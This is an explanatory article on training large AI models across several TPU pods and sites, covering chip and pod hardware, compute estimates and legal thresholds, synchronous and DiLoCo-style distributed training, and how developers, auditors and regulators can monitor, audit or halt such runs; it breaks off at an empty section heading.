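# Training frontier AI models across several TPU pods, and how such runs can be supervised

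## TPU pods, training runs and compute thresholds

A tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for training and running neural networks. Google installs thousands of TPUs in pods, groups of chips that share one fast, dedicated network. A developer can train a model on a whole pod much as if it were a single computer, but training the largest models now takes more than one pod. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model on several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre.

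A multi-pod run is a training run that uses two or more pods at the same time. If the pods are in different data centres under one operator, it is also a multi-site run. Some laws attach duties to a model based on how much computation went into training it, so someone has to add up the computation done by all the pods. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators may also want to see what a run is doing, check what it did, or stop it, which is harder when the run is spread over many machines.

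### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task is to predict the next token in a text. Training repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times.

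The step starts with a batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the network with the current weights and obtain, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. The loss is a single number for how poor those predictions were. Usually it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: a p of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a p of 0.25 about 1.39. The backward pass then works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Last comes the weight update, which moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form this is

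w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. Large runs mostly use a refined rule (an "optimiser") that also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight. When several groups of chips train copies of the same model, they have to combine their results at some point, and that exchange is what makes many pods into one run.

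Hardware fails during runs that last weeks, so developers save checkpoints at intervals. A checkpoint holds the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the step number, and usually also the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generators. After a failure, the developer reloads the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. A common optimiser keeps two averages per weight, so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about 12 terabytes at four bytes per number. The weights alone are enough to run the model, so an evaluator can test a checkpoint long before the run ends.

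Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, which is long, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly by training on chosen example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the developer's software rewards the good ones. *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes pre-training as one sustained job that can occupy a full pod, whereas reinforcement learning often needs two kinds of job side by side, one generating attempts and the other updating the weights. The generating jobs look much like ordinary use of a finished model. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

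### From chip to pod

A TPU chip does the arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. In Ironwood, the current generation, every four chips share a host, which is a computer with a general-purpose processor. Google Cloud's *Training on TPU slices* explains that the host loads and prepares the data. Sixteen hosts and their 64 chips fill one rack. Google calls those 64 chips a cube because they are linked in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips and 2,304 hosts.

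Google's engineers often call the full set a "superpod" and sometimes use "pod" for a few cubes. The full set is what matters for large training runs. Kubernetes, the software Google's customers use to manage Ironwood jobs, also has "pods", but those are groups of software containers, not hardware.

A slice is the part of a pod that one job gets. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* defines it as a set of chips that are all in the same pod and communicate over the pod's dedicated network. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*, a pod of that generation has 8,960 chips but the largest single slice has 6,144, and a customer who needs more must combine slices, up to 18,432 chips. A job that runs on two slices may therefore use one pod or two, so the number of slices is a poor guide to the number of pods.

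That dedicated network is the inter-chip interconnect, or ICI. Each Ironwood chip has six ICI links, one to each neighbour in a 3D torus, which is a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are also connected. The links within a cube are copper, and those between cubes are optical fibres that run through optical circuit switches.

An optical circuit switch uses mirrors to join one fibre directly to another. Jouppi and Swing (2023) explain that Google sets the mirrors when it assigns the slice at the start of each job, and that the switch does not sort packets of data as an ordinary network switch does. It passes light along without reading the data it carries. On TPU v2 and v3, Google's scheduler had to find 128 idle chips next to one another before it could start a 128-chip job; with the optical switches, it can use any two cubes in the pod.

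The same freedom lets Google replace broken parts, which a machine of this size needs. If each host works 99.9% of the time and hosts fail independently, all 2,304 hosts of an Ironwood pod are working at once only about 10% of the time. Jouppi and colleagues give the need for spares as the reason for the pod's unusual number of chips, which lets it hold four slices of 2,048 chips and still have 16 cubes in reserve. When a cube fails, the switches connect a spare in its place, and the job resumes from a checkpoint.

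The data-centre network connects pods with each other and brings in training data from storage. An Ironwood chip can send 600 gigabytes per second over its six ICI links combined, while Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second of data-centre bandwidth per chip. The links within a pod are therefore nearly fifty times faster, which largely determines how engineers divide a model among pods. Long-distance links between sites add further delay.

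### Eight generations of TPU

The first TPU, from 2015, only ran models that had already been trained. Jouppi and colleagues compare the five generations that Google built for training, starting with TPU v2, and the table below adds TPU 8t, the training chip of the eighth generation. Speeds are peak values in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, and one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

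| Generation | Year | Chips per pod | Peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Peak per pod (exaFLOP/s) | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | 46 | 0.01 | BF16 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 123 | 0.13 | BF16 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 275 | 1.1 | BF16 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 459 | 4.1 | BF16 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 2,307 | 21.3 | BF16 |
| TPU 8t | announced 2026 | 9,600 | 12,600 | 121 | FP4 |

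The number format in the last column affects how the speeds compare. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4, and a chip processes shorter numbers faster but with less precision. Ironwood's peak in FP8 is 42.5 exaFLOP/s, twice its BF16 peak. Google's headline figure of a 3,600-fold gain in pod speed since TPU v2 compares Ironwood in FP8 with TPU v2 in BF16. The gain is about 1,800-fold when both are measured in BF16.

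The same caution applies to TPU 8t. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, gives 121 exaFLOP/s per pod and "nearly 3x" the performance of the previous generation. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the 121 exaFLOP/s is an FP4 figure and that not every function can use FP4. Dividing 121 exaFLOP/s by Ironwood's FP8 peak gives 2.8, so the "nearly 3x" probably compares two different formats. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, also give the chip's speed only in FP4. It is therefore hard to state a like-for-like gain in training speed, and the pod itself has grown by only 4%.

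The number of pods that Google can connect has grown. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, say the new network can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, about 14 pods, and more than a million across several sites. These figures describe the network's capacity and do not come from an actual training run. In mid-November 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed TPU 8t as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest training pod that customers could use.

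### FLOP, training compute and thresholds

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Manufacturers write this rate as "FLOPS" or "Flops", which can be confused with a number of operations. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

For the usual kind of language model there is a short estimate:

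C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes described earlier. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N FLOP per token in total. The backward pass takes about twice as much, or 4N, because the chips must compute how the loss depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 that Jouppi and colleagues use.

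The estimate leaves out some computation, most importantly the comparison of tokens with one another in very long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, N must be the number of parameters each token uses. The formula suits pre-training much better than reinforcement learning, where the chips also perform many operations to generate attempts.

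A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models sets one of 10^26 FLOP. Which work counts towards the total depends on the text of each law. California's threshold is about 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

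How long does one Ironwood pod need for 10^26 FLOP? No run reaches the peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. Assume 40% of peak, a reasonable figure for a large run:

- peak speed: 9,216 chips × 2,307 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 2.13 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- speed in practice: 0.4 × 2.13 × 10^19 ≈ 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- time: 10^26 ÷ (8.5 × 10^18) ≈ 1.18 × 10^7 seconds, or about 136 days

An Ironwood pod could train GPT-3 in about ten hours and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in four and a half months. The larger run would take nearly two years on a TPU v5p pod, the previous generation of training pod, so developers had little choice but to use several pods for a run that size. Ten Ironwood pods would need about two weeks if nothing were lost in joining them, and the time saved is reason enough for a company racing its competitors to use more than one. Some machine time is normally lost, and engineers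 call the share that produces lasting progress "goodput". At the 93% goodput that Google reported for Gemini 2.5, the ten pods would need about one more day.

In this example, each of the ten pods performs 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the run. Someone who knew only one pod's total could not tell whether that pod had trained a whole model or part of a larger one.

### Monitoring, auditing and intervening

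Supervising a training run involves monitoring, auditing and intervention. Monitoring means watching the run as it happens, in time to act on the findings. A developer's engineers do this constantly when they track the loss and look for faulty chips, and an evaluator might do it by testing checkpoints as they appear. Auditing means checking claims about a run, either after it has ended or from outside the company conducting it. An auditor might compare a developer's declared compute with machine records, or repeat a small part of the training to see whether it produces the same weights. Intervention means changing the run by pausing it, returning it to an earlier checkpoint, withholding chips from it or ending it.

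These activities require different kinds of access, and people with one kind often lack another. For example, an auditor with a complete archive cannot stop a run, while a data centre operator can cut the power to a pod without knowing which model it was training. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it holds all the information and controls, so supervision is difficult mainly for outsiders. Vahdat (2026) reports in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier AI laboratories, and that some customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres. The chip maker, data centre operator and model developer may then be three separate companies, with the information and controls divided among them.

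Using more pods also shortens the time in which anyone can act. A regulator who received weekly reports would get 19 during the 136-day run on one pod, but only one during the ten-pod run, which would end before the second report arrived.

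## Training one model in step across several pods

The usual way to train one model on several pods is synchronous data parallelism. Each pod keeps a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the text. At every step the pods average their gradients and wait until all have the result before starting the next step, so the copies stay identical. Google used this method for every large model whose multi-pod training it has described.

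### One step, from batch to update

A large model does not fit on one chip. A TPU v5p has 95 gibibytes (102 gigabytes) of memory, according to Google Cloud, so the 12-terabyte training state of a trillion-parameter model would fill 118 chips. Engineers therefore split, or shard, the model so that each chip stores and computes only part of it.

Google published the layout for one small case in *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on its Gemma models. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma on 16 pods of TPU v5e, a smaller chip that comes in pods of 256. Sixteen chips shared each copy of the model, so a pod held 16 copies and the whole run held 256. With larger models, a pod usually holds a single copy. One step then goes like this:

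1. The hosts load the batch, and each pod gets a different part of it.
2. Each pod runs the forward and backward passes on its part. Its chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another over the pod's own network, the ICI.
3. The chips in a pod add up their gradients, also over the ICI. Each chip ends up with a different piece of the pod's gradient.
4. Over the data-centre network, each chip exchanges its piece with the chips that hold the same piece in the other pods, and together they compute the average.
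5. Every pod applies that average to its weights. All pods started from the same weights, so they arrive at the same new ones.

The average in the fourth step is

g = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_P) / P

where P is the number of pods and g_1 to g_P are their gradients. The loss is itself an average over tokens, so g equals the gradient of the whole batch as long as every pod had the same number of tokens. Apart from rounding, several pods compute what one gigantic pod would have computed. The price is that every pod waits for the slowest one at every step.

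### Traffic inside a pod and between pods

Sharding produces far more traffic than averaging does. In tensor parallelism, a group of chips splits each weight matrix, and the chips must combine their partial results in every layer before starting the next. Engineers usually add a second method, in which each chip stores a small part of the weights and collects the rest of what it needs for a layer just before using it. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online guide to training on TPUs, puts the useful limit of tensor parallelism at groups of 8 to 16 chips for most models.

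Suppose a v5p pod trains a trillion-parameter model in groups of 16. Each chip has to collect a sixteenth of the weights, which is 125 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, during the forward pass and again during the backward pass. A v5p chip can receive at most 600 gigabytes per second over the ICI, so each pass needs at least 0.2 seconds of communication. The chip's share of the data-centre network is 50 gigabits (6.25 gigabytes) per second, so the same transfer would take 20 seconds over that network.

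The exchange between pods is much lighter, because each chip sends only its own piece of the gradient:

- whole gradient: 10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes
- piece per chip: 2 terabytes ÷ 8,960 chips ≈ 223 megabytes
- time to send it: 223 megabytes ÷ 6.25 gigabytes per second ≈ 36 milliseconds

That is the time for two pods. With more pods, the exchange has two stages, one to sum the pieces and one to distribute the results, and the time approaches 71 milliseconds. Sending gradients at 32 bits per number for better precision doubles the time again.

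These exchanges are short compared with the arithmetic. If each pod gets a million tokens per step and runs at 40% of its peak speed, the forward and backward passes together take about 3.7 seconds. An exchange of 71 milliseconds would add 2% to that time even if the chips sat idle during it. Usually they keep computing, because the backward pass starts at the last layer and the chips can send that layer's gradient while they work on the earlier ones.

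How little text can a pod process before the exchange starts to hold it up? In the backward pass the chips perform 4 FLOP per parameter and token, and with many pods they send about 4 bytes per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, B the tokens per pod, M the chips per pod, C the speed of a chip and W its data-centre bandwidth, then

time to compute = 4NB / (MC)

time to exchange = 4N / (MW)

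The first is longer when B is greater than C/W. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives this threshold as about 71,000 tokens per pod for TPU v5p, regardless of the size of the model or the number of chips, which cancel out. Traffic inside the pod sets a stricter limit. With a model the size of Llama 3 70B, a v5p chip needs roughly 100 tokens per step to stay busy, or about 900,000 tokens for a full pod. So within one site, the slower network is usually not the bottleneck.

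Mixture-of-experts models are less favourable because the chips compute with only a few of the sub-networks for each token but must exchange gradients for all of them. In a model with 18 times as many parameters as each token uses, the threshold rises from 71,000 tokens to about 1.3 million. Developers cannot solve this by making the batch ever larger, because beyond some size the extra text hardly improves the gradient.

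### Links between sites

Inside a site, the capacity of the data-centre network grows with the number of hosts, because each host has its own connection. The connections of one v5p pod add up to 448 terabits per second. Between sites, all pods have to share whatever fibre the company has laid or rented. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, can carry 200 terabits per second, which is less than half the combined capacity of one v5p pod's connections.

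Engineers can reduce the data sent between sites by averaging gradients within each site first, so that each site sends only one. For a model with a trillion parameters, that gradient is still 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. Sending it takes 80 milliseconds at MAREA's full capacity, 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second and 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit business internet line.

Distance adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a site 1,000 kilometres away adds 5 milliseconds in each direction to a step that lasts several seconds. Bandwidth is the tighter limit, though a company with enough money can buy more. A company with limited bandwidth can exchange updates less often, as a family of methods called DiLoCo does, but the copies of the model then diverge between exchanges.

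### One program for all the pods

Thousands of hosts need instructions about what to run and in what order. In the most common arrangement, engineers start the same program on every host, and each host directs its own chips. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pathways* that this arrangement confined JAX, Google's main programming framework for TPUs, to a single pod, because the chips could exchange data only over the ICI. They built a system, also called Pathways, in which one program directs all the chips in all the pods.

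That program, the controller, runs on an ordinary computer. It breaks the training step into pieces whose chip and memory needs it can calculate in advance. A resource manager decides which chips will run each piece. A scheduler in each pod then makes every chip run the pieces in the same order. The order matters because a TPU does one thing at a time, so if two chips started different pieces and each waited for data from the other, both would wait forever. The controller's messages travel over the slower network, so Pathways sends the instructions for later pieces while the chips are still working on earlier ones.

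Barham and colleagues measured how much this central control slows training. On 2,048 TPUs, it added no delay when each piece of work lasted at least 35 milliseconds. Models of up to 11 billion parameters trained at the same speed as under JAX's own system. The most relevant test trained models of 64 billion and 136 billion parameters on two separate groups of TPUs joined only by the data-centre network. This slower link reduced training speed by about 3% compared with a single group with the same total number of chips. Each group in the larger test had only 1,024 TPU cores, far fewer than a modern pod.

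The gradients travel directly between the hosts and should never pass through the controller, where large transfers can exhaust memory. When engineers at Google tried to restore a 135-gibibyte checkpoint through a controller-side process with 100 gigabytes of memory, the process ran out of memory and the recovery failed every time. They fixed this by having each TPU host read its own part of the checkpoint directly from storage.

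A single controller matters for supervision because it gives one program an overview of the entire system. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini Team, 2025) describes using the controller to follow training metrics, find slow machines and trace silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware returns wrong results without an error message. Developers can instead run a multi-pod job with one process per host, but then no single process has that overview.

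### What Google has reported about its own runs

Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, on two TPU v4 pods. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first Gemini generation, on TPU v4 pods in several data centres, sharding the model inside each pod and using data parallelism between pods. The Gemini Team found Google's network fast enough to keep the pods in step. The paper does not give the number of pods or data centres.

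The team reported a goodput of 97% for the largest job, up from 85%, mostly because it changed how the run recovered from failures. Reading a checkpoint from storage is slow, so the team kept spare copies of the model's state in the machines' memory. After a failure, the affected machines could copy the state from a healthy replica.

The job with the most pods was a demonstration that Google Cloud ran in November 2023 on 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods (Anantharaman, 2023, *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job*). The pods were small, and all 199 together had about half the peak speed of one Ironwood pod. Each pod held one copy of a model with up to 128 billion parameters. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic, the full cluster reached 5.32 × 10^18 operations per second, about a quarter of its 8-bit peak. Anantharaman reports speeds and start-up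 times but no finished model.

The job also had a bottleneck outside the training step, in the connection to storage. The cluster had 73,400 terabits per second of capacity inside its pods and 1,270 between them, but only 1 terabit per second to storage. If every pod had loaded its own copy of a 1.5-terabyte checkpoint, starting the job would have taken about 40 minutes. Google's engineers had one pod load the checkpoint and pass it to the others, which should take about 16 seconds.

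Google again used several sites to train Gemini 2.5 in 2025, this time with TPU v5p pods. Google quotes a goodput of 93% for this run, which is not quite comparable with Gemini Ultra's 97% because the Gemini Ultra figure counted only useful new steps. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the 93% is the share of time in which the TPUs were computing, and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or rollbacks during debugging. Excluding those steps gives Gemini 2.5 a goodput of about 89%.

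Google did not disclose how many pods it used. Epoch AI estimates 2 to 20, assuming a 100-day run, a total of 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 30% of peak speed. That estimate uses 918 teraFLOP/s as the 8-bit peak of a v5p chip, but Google Cloud lists 459 teraFLOP/s for both 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. At the lower speed, the same assumptions give about 5 to 47 pods. Outsiders who have to infer a run's size from its published description can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

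The distance between the sites is just as unclear. Epoch AI suspects the sites are two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on one campus in Ohio, while Jouppi and colleagues describe training across "multiple regions" and cite the Gemini 2.5 run. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, found two areas where Google has several large AI sites, one in Ohio and one spanning Iowa and Nebraska. In the second area, three sites are about 15 miles apart and a fourth is about 50 miles away. At 50 miles the signal delay is under half a millisecond, so either account is technically plausible.

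Google has disclosed less about later models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names TPUs as the hardware and describes pods in general terms, but gives no number of chips, pods or sites. In *Google challenges Nvidia*, the journalist Jérôme Marin (2025) reports that Google told him it had trained the model entirely on its own TPUs. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, but there seems to be no public account of its pods and sites comparable to the one for Gemini 2.5.

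Google's Virgo network can join more than a million TPU 8t chips across sites. A million chips would fill about 104 pods. Vahdat and Lohmeyer say the network has four times the bandwidth of earlier generations.

### Running on with fewer slices

In synchronous training, the average needs a contribution from every pod, so one broken machine can halt all of them, and in a large run some machine is nearly always broken. Vasudev and Pichika (2026), in *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, calculate that an Ironwood pod has at least 130 of its 144 cubes fully working for 95% of a month. If pods fail independently, ten pods are all at that level only about 60% of the time.

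Google handles failures through elasticity, which means that when a slice fails, the run continues on the remaining slices and the failed one rejoins after repair. The remaining slices still have everything the run needs because each slice holds an identical copy of the model. During the training of *Gemini 2.5*, hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas earlier runs had waited ten minutes or more for healthy machines. While a slice was out of action, training continued at about 97% of normal speed.

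At three failures an hour, ten-minute delays would waste half of the run's time, and 40-second delays about 3%. In the actual run, the TPUs were not computing 6.6% of the time. About half of that time went to elastic reconfiguration, and the rest to rare cases in which elasticity failed. The Gemini Team did not say whether the remaining slices took over the missing share of each batch or trained on a smaller batch until the repair.

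A small public test shows the recovery process in more detail. Engineers at Google trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 48 TPU v5e chips in three slices, using Pathways and MaxText, Google's open-source training program. They then killed one of the worker processes without warning:

| Time after the failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 seconds | Training appeared to continue, up to step 3,388 |
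| about 13 seconds | Pathways noticed the missing worker and reported an error to the controller |
| about 64 seconds | A replacement worker had started, and the controller began the recovery |
| about 1 minute 50 seconds | The run completed step 3,301, after reloading the checkpoint from step 3,300 |

The run lost 88 steps, or about 14 seconds of training, because it had to go back to the last complete checkpoint. The controller kept running, so the engineers did not have to restart the whole job. The test used the simpler of MaxText's two modes, which pauses training until the missing slice returns. The engineers did not try the other mode, which continues with fewer slices, as in the Gemini 2.5 run. They warn that the current version of MaxText shuts down if a slice fails while the program is writing a checkpoint.

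The software reacts the same way to the loss of a slice, whatever the cause. If someone deliberately switches off one slice of an elastic run, the others may therefore keep running.

### Power supply and training across sites

Other developers have also trained models across sites. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and that Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions of its Azure cloud. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, but the agreement does not show whether it trains single models across several sites.

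The main reason to spread a run across several sites is electricity. Developers want sites of several gigawatts, and few places can supply that much. Epoch AI reports that US grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more. Even the strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer who might not stay, and using several smaller sites in different regions spreads that risk.

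Epoch AI studied whether a developer could get around the problem by running one 10-gigawatt training job across many sites. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data centre next to each one. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring would connect the data centres. They would hold about 3.7 million NVIDIA GPUs, which most other developers use instead of TPUs, and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 500 times California's threshold.

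The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed ordinary synchronous data parallelism between the sites and worked out whether the exchange would fit into each step:

- number of steps: 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million
- time per step: 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds
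- data on each link: 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits in each direction
- exchange: about 190 milliseconds to send the data at 6 petabits per second, plus 24 milliseconds for the distance

The exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, or just under 5% of a step. In the worst case, with no overlap between communication and computation, the run would last five days longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. Epoch AI concluded that such a run is technically feasible with existing network equipment.

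The result depends heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on much smaller runs. That figure is about 17 times the largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3, an open model that Epoch AI takes as a reference. With a batch of DeepSeek-V3's size, a step would last less than 0.3 seconds, and the exchange would take about 80% of that time. The developer could shorten the exchange by laying more fibre, but the 24-millisecond delay due to distance would remain. Reinforcement learning would be easier to spread out than the pre-training in this example, because the machines that generate attempts do not need to exchange gradients at every step.

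Epoch AI still expects companies to build single large campuses for as long as they can find the power. More sites mean more links that can fail, more complicated software and separate permits in many jurisdictions. At around 10 gigawatts, it expects companies to start joining sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. The Gemini runs used multiple sites at a much smaller scale. By Epoch AI's figures, one v5p pod draws about 9 megawatts, so even 47 of them would have needed less than half a gigawatt.

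## Training with infrequent exchange between sites

Keeping distant pods synchronized requires links that carry terabits per second. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less bandwidth because the sites exchange results only occasionally. Google DeepMind has published three versions. The first reduced the total amount of data exchanged, the second spread the traffic evenly over time, and the third allowed the rest of a run to continue when one site fails.

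In all three, a learner is a group of chips that trains its own copy of the model. A learner can be a slice, a pod or a whole site, and its chips still train synchronously.

### Local steps and an outer update

The original method, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*, repeats a simple cycle:

1. All learners start from the same weights.
2. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
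3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and sends the difference, known as the outer gradient.
4. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, uses the average difference to update the starting weights, and all learners continue from the result.

With M learners, the update is

Δ = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

where θ stands for the starting weights and θ_1 to θ_M for the learners' weights after H steps. The simplest outer optimiser just subtracts Δ, which amounts to averaging the learners' weights. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two learners move it to 0.46 and 0.42. The differences are 0.04 and 0.08, their average is 0.06, and the new weight is 0.44. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

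If H is 1 and the learners use the simplest update rule, DiLoCo is the same as synchronous data parallelism. With a larger H, the learners' weights drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from what a single large machine would compute, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 steps of conventional training, eight learners trained it for another 64,000 steps and exchanged their results every 500 steps. The final perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of data and compute. It made little difference whether the learners received similar texts or texts on different subjects. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

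Adding more learners soon helped little, however. Going from 8 learners to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. These models were also tiny, with at most 400 million parameters.

### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange still moves all the weights at once while the learners wait. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per number, that is 16 terabits. If a step takes 5 seconds and H is 500, the learners exchange weights after every 42 minutes of training. Over a link of 133 gigabits per second, each exchange would take two minutes and lengthen the run by about 5%. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take 27 minutes and the run would last 64% longer.

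Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of that waiting in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged the fragments in turn. The learners keep training while a fragment is being sent, then blend in the merged version when it arrives. Sending the outer gradients at 4 bits per number reduces the traffic further.

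For the same trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps, each site would have to send:

- all the weights at every step: 16 terabits ÷ 5 seconds = 3.2 terabits per second
- one of 24 fragments at every step: 0.67 terabits ÷ 5 seconds ≈ 133 gigabits per second
- the same fragment at 4 bits per number: about 33 gigabits per second

These figures are for two sites. If eight sites pass the data round in a ring, each needs 1.75 times as much bandwidth, or about 233 gigabits per second for 16-bit fragments. That is still small for a data centre, since the network connections of five TPU v5p chips could carry it.

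A merged fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives because the learners have kept training. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. In the comparison that used the most data, two learners trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Streaming DiLoCo and synchronous training both ended with a loss of 2.45, but the synchronous run exchanged 4,418 terabytes, 400 times as much as Streaming DiLoCo's 11. On a link of 1 gigabit per second, the synchronous run would have taken 1,097 hours and the Streaming DiLoCo run less than nine.

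Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters this way. Their bandwidth figures for a 100-billion-parameter model come from a simulator that ignores the networks inside the data centres.

### Letting learners run at their own pace

In both earlier versions, every learner had to take part in each exchange, so one broken machine could still hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) dropped this requirement. A central process, the syncer, keeps the shared version of the weights and merges whatever updates the learners have ready. It runs on ordinary processors rather than TPUs.

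After every step, each learner tells the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for an update, the syncer proceeds as follows:

1. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
2. It waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that more learners can take part.
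3. It fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their versions and applies the outer optimiser.
4. It sends the new fragment to all connected learners, which overwrite their own copy and carry on.

The grace window costs no training time as long as it fits into the slack in the schedule. In the experiments, the whole exchange had to finish within two training steps, so

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

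If each step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 1 second, and merging and sending take 4 seconds, the slack is 5 seconds. The syncer uses only part of it, to leave a safety margin.

Learners that have done more work count for more in the merge. Each learner's weight in the average is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose two learners have each taken 24 steps since the last update. The first has processed 24 million tokens, and the second, which has lost half its chips, has processed 12 million. Their weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 0.5 = 6, so the first learner supplies 80% of the average and the second 20%. If the weights depended only on the number of tokens, the split would be 67% to 33%. The formula gives extra weight to large batches because their gradient estimates are less noisy.

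Another problem is that the learners' outer gradients partly cancel when averaged, because they point in almost perpendicular directions. The average of eight equally long gradients is only about 35% as long as each one. The team therefore averages length and direction separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised a small model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests.

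After a brief absence, a learner resumes with its old weights, and the fragments it regularly receives bring it up to date. After a longer absence, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner, which can usually keep training during the transfer. The run can therefore continue when a site fails or is deliberately shut down.

At any moment, the learners hold slightly different versions of the model and the syncer holds the merged one, so saving a checkpoint takes some coordination. The syncer saves its own state and attaches a marker to its next messages, and each learner saves its state when the marker arrives. The course of training also depends on which learner happens to report first, but Google can still repeat a run exactly because the system logs these events.

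### Tests with simulated failures

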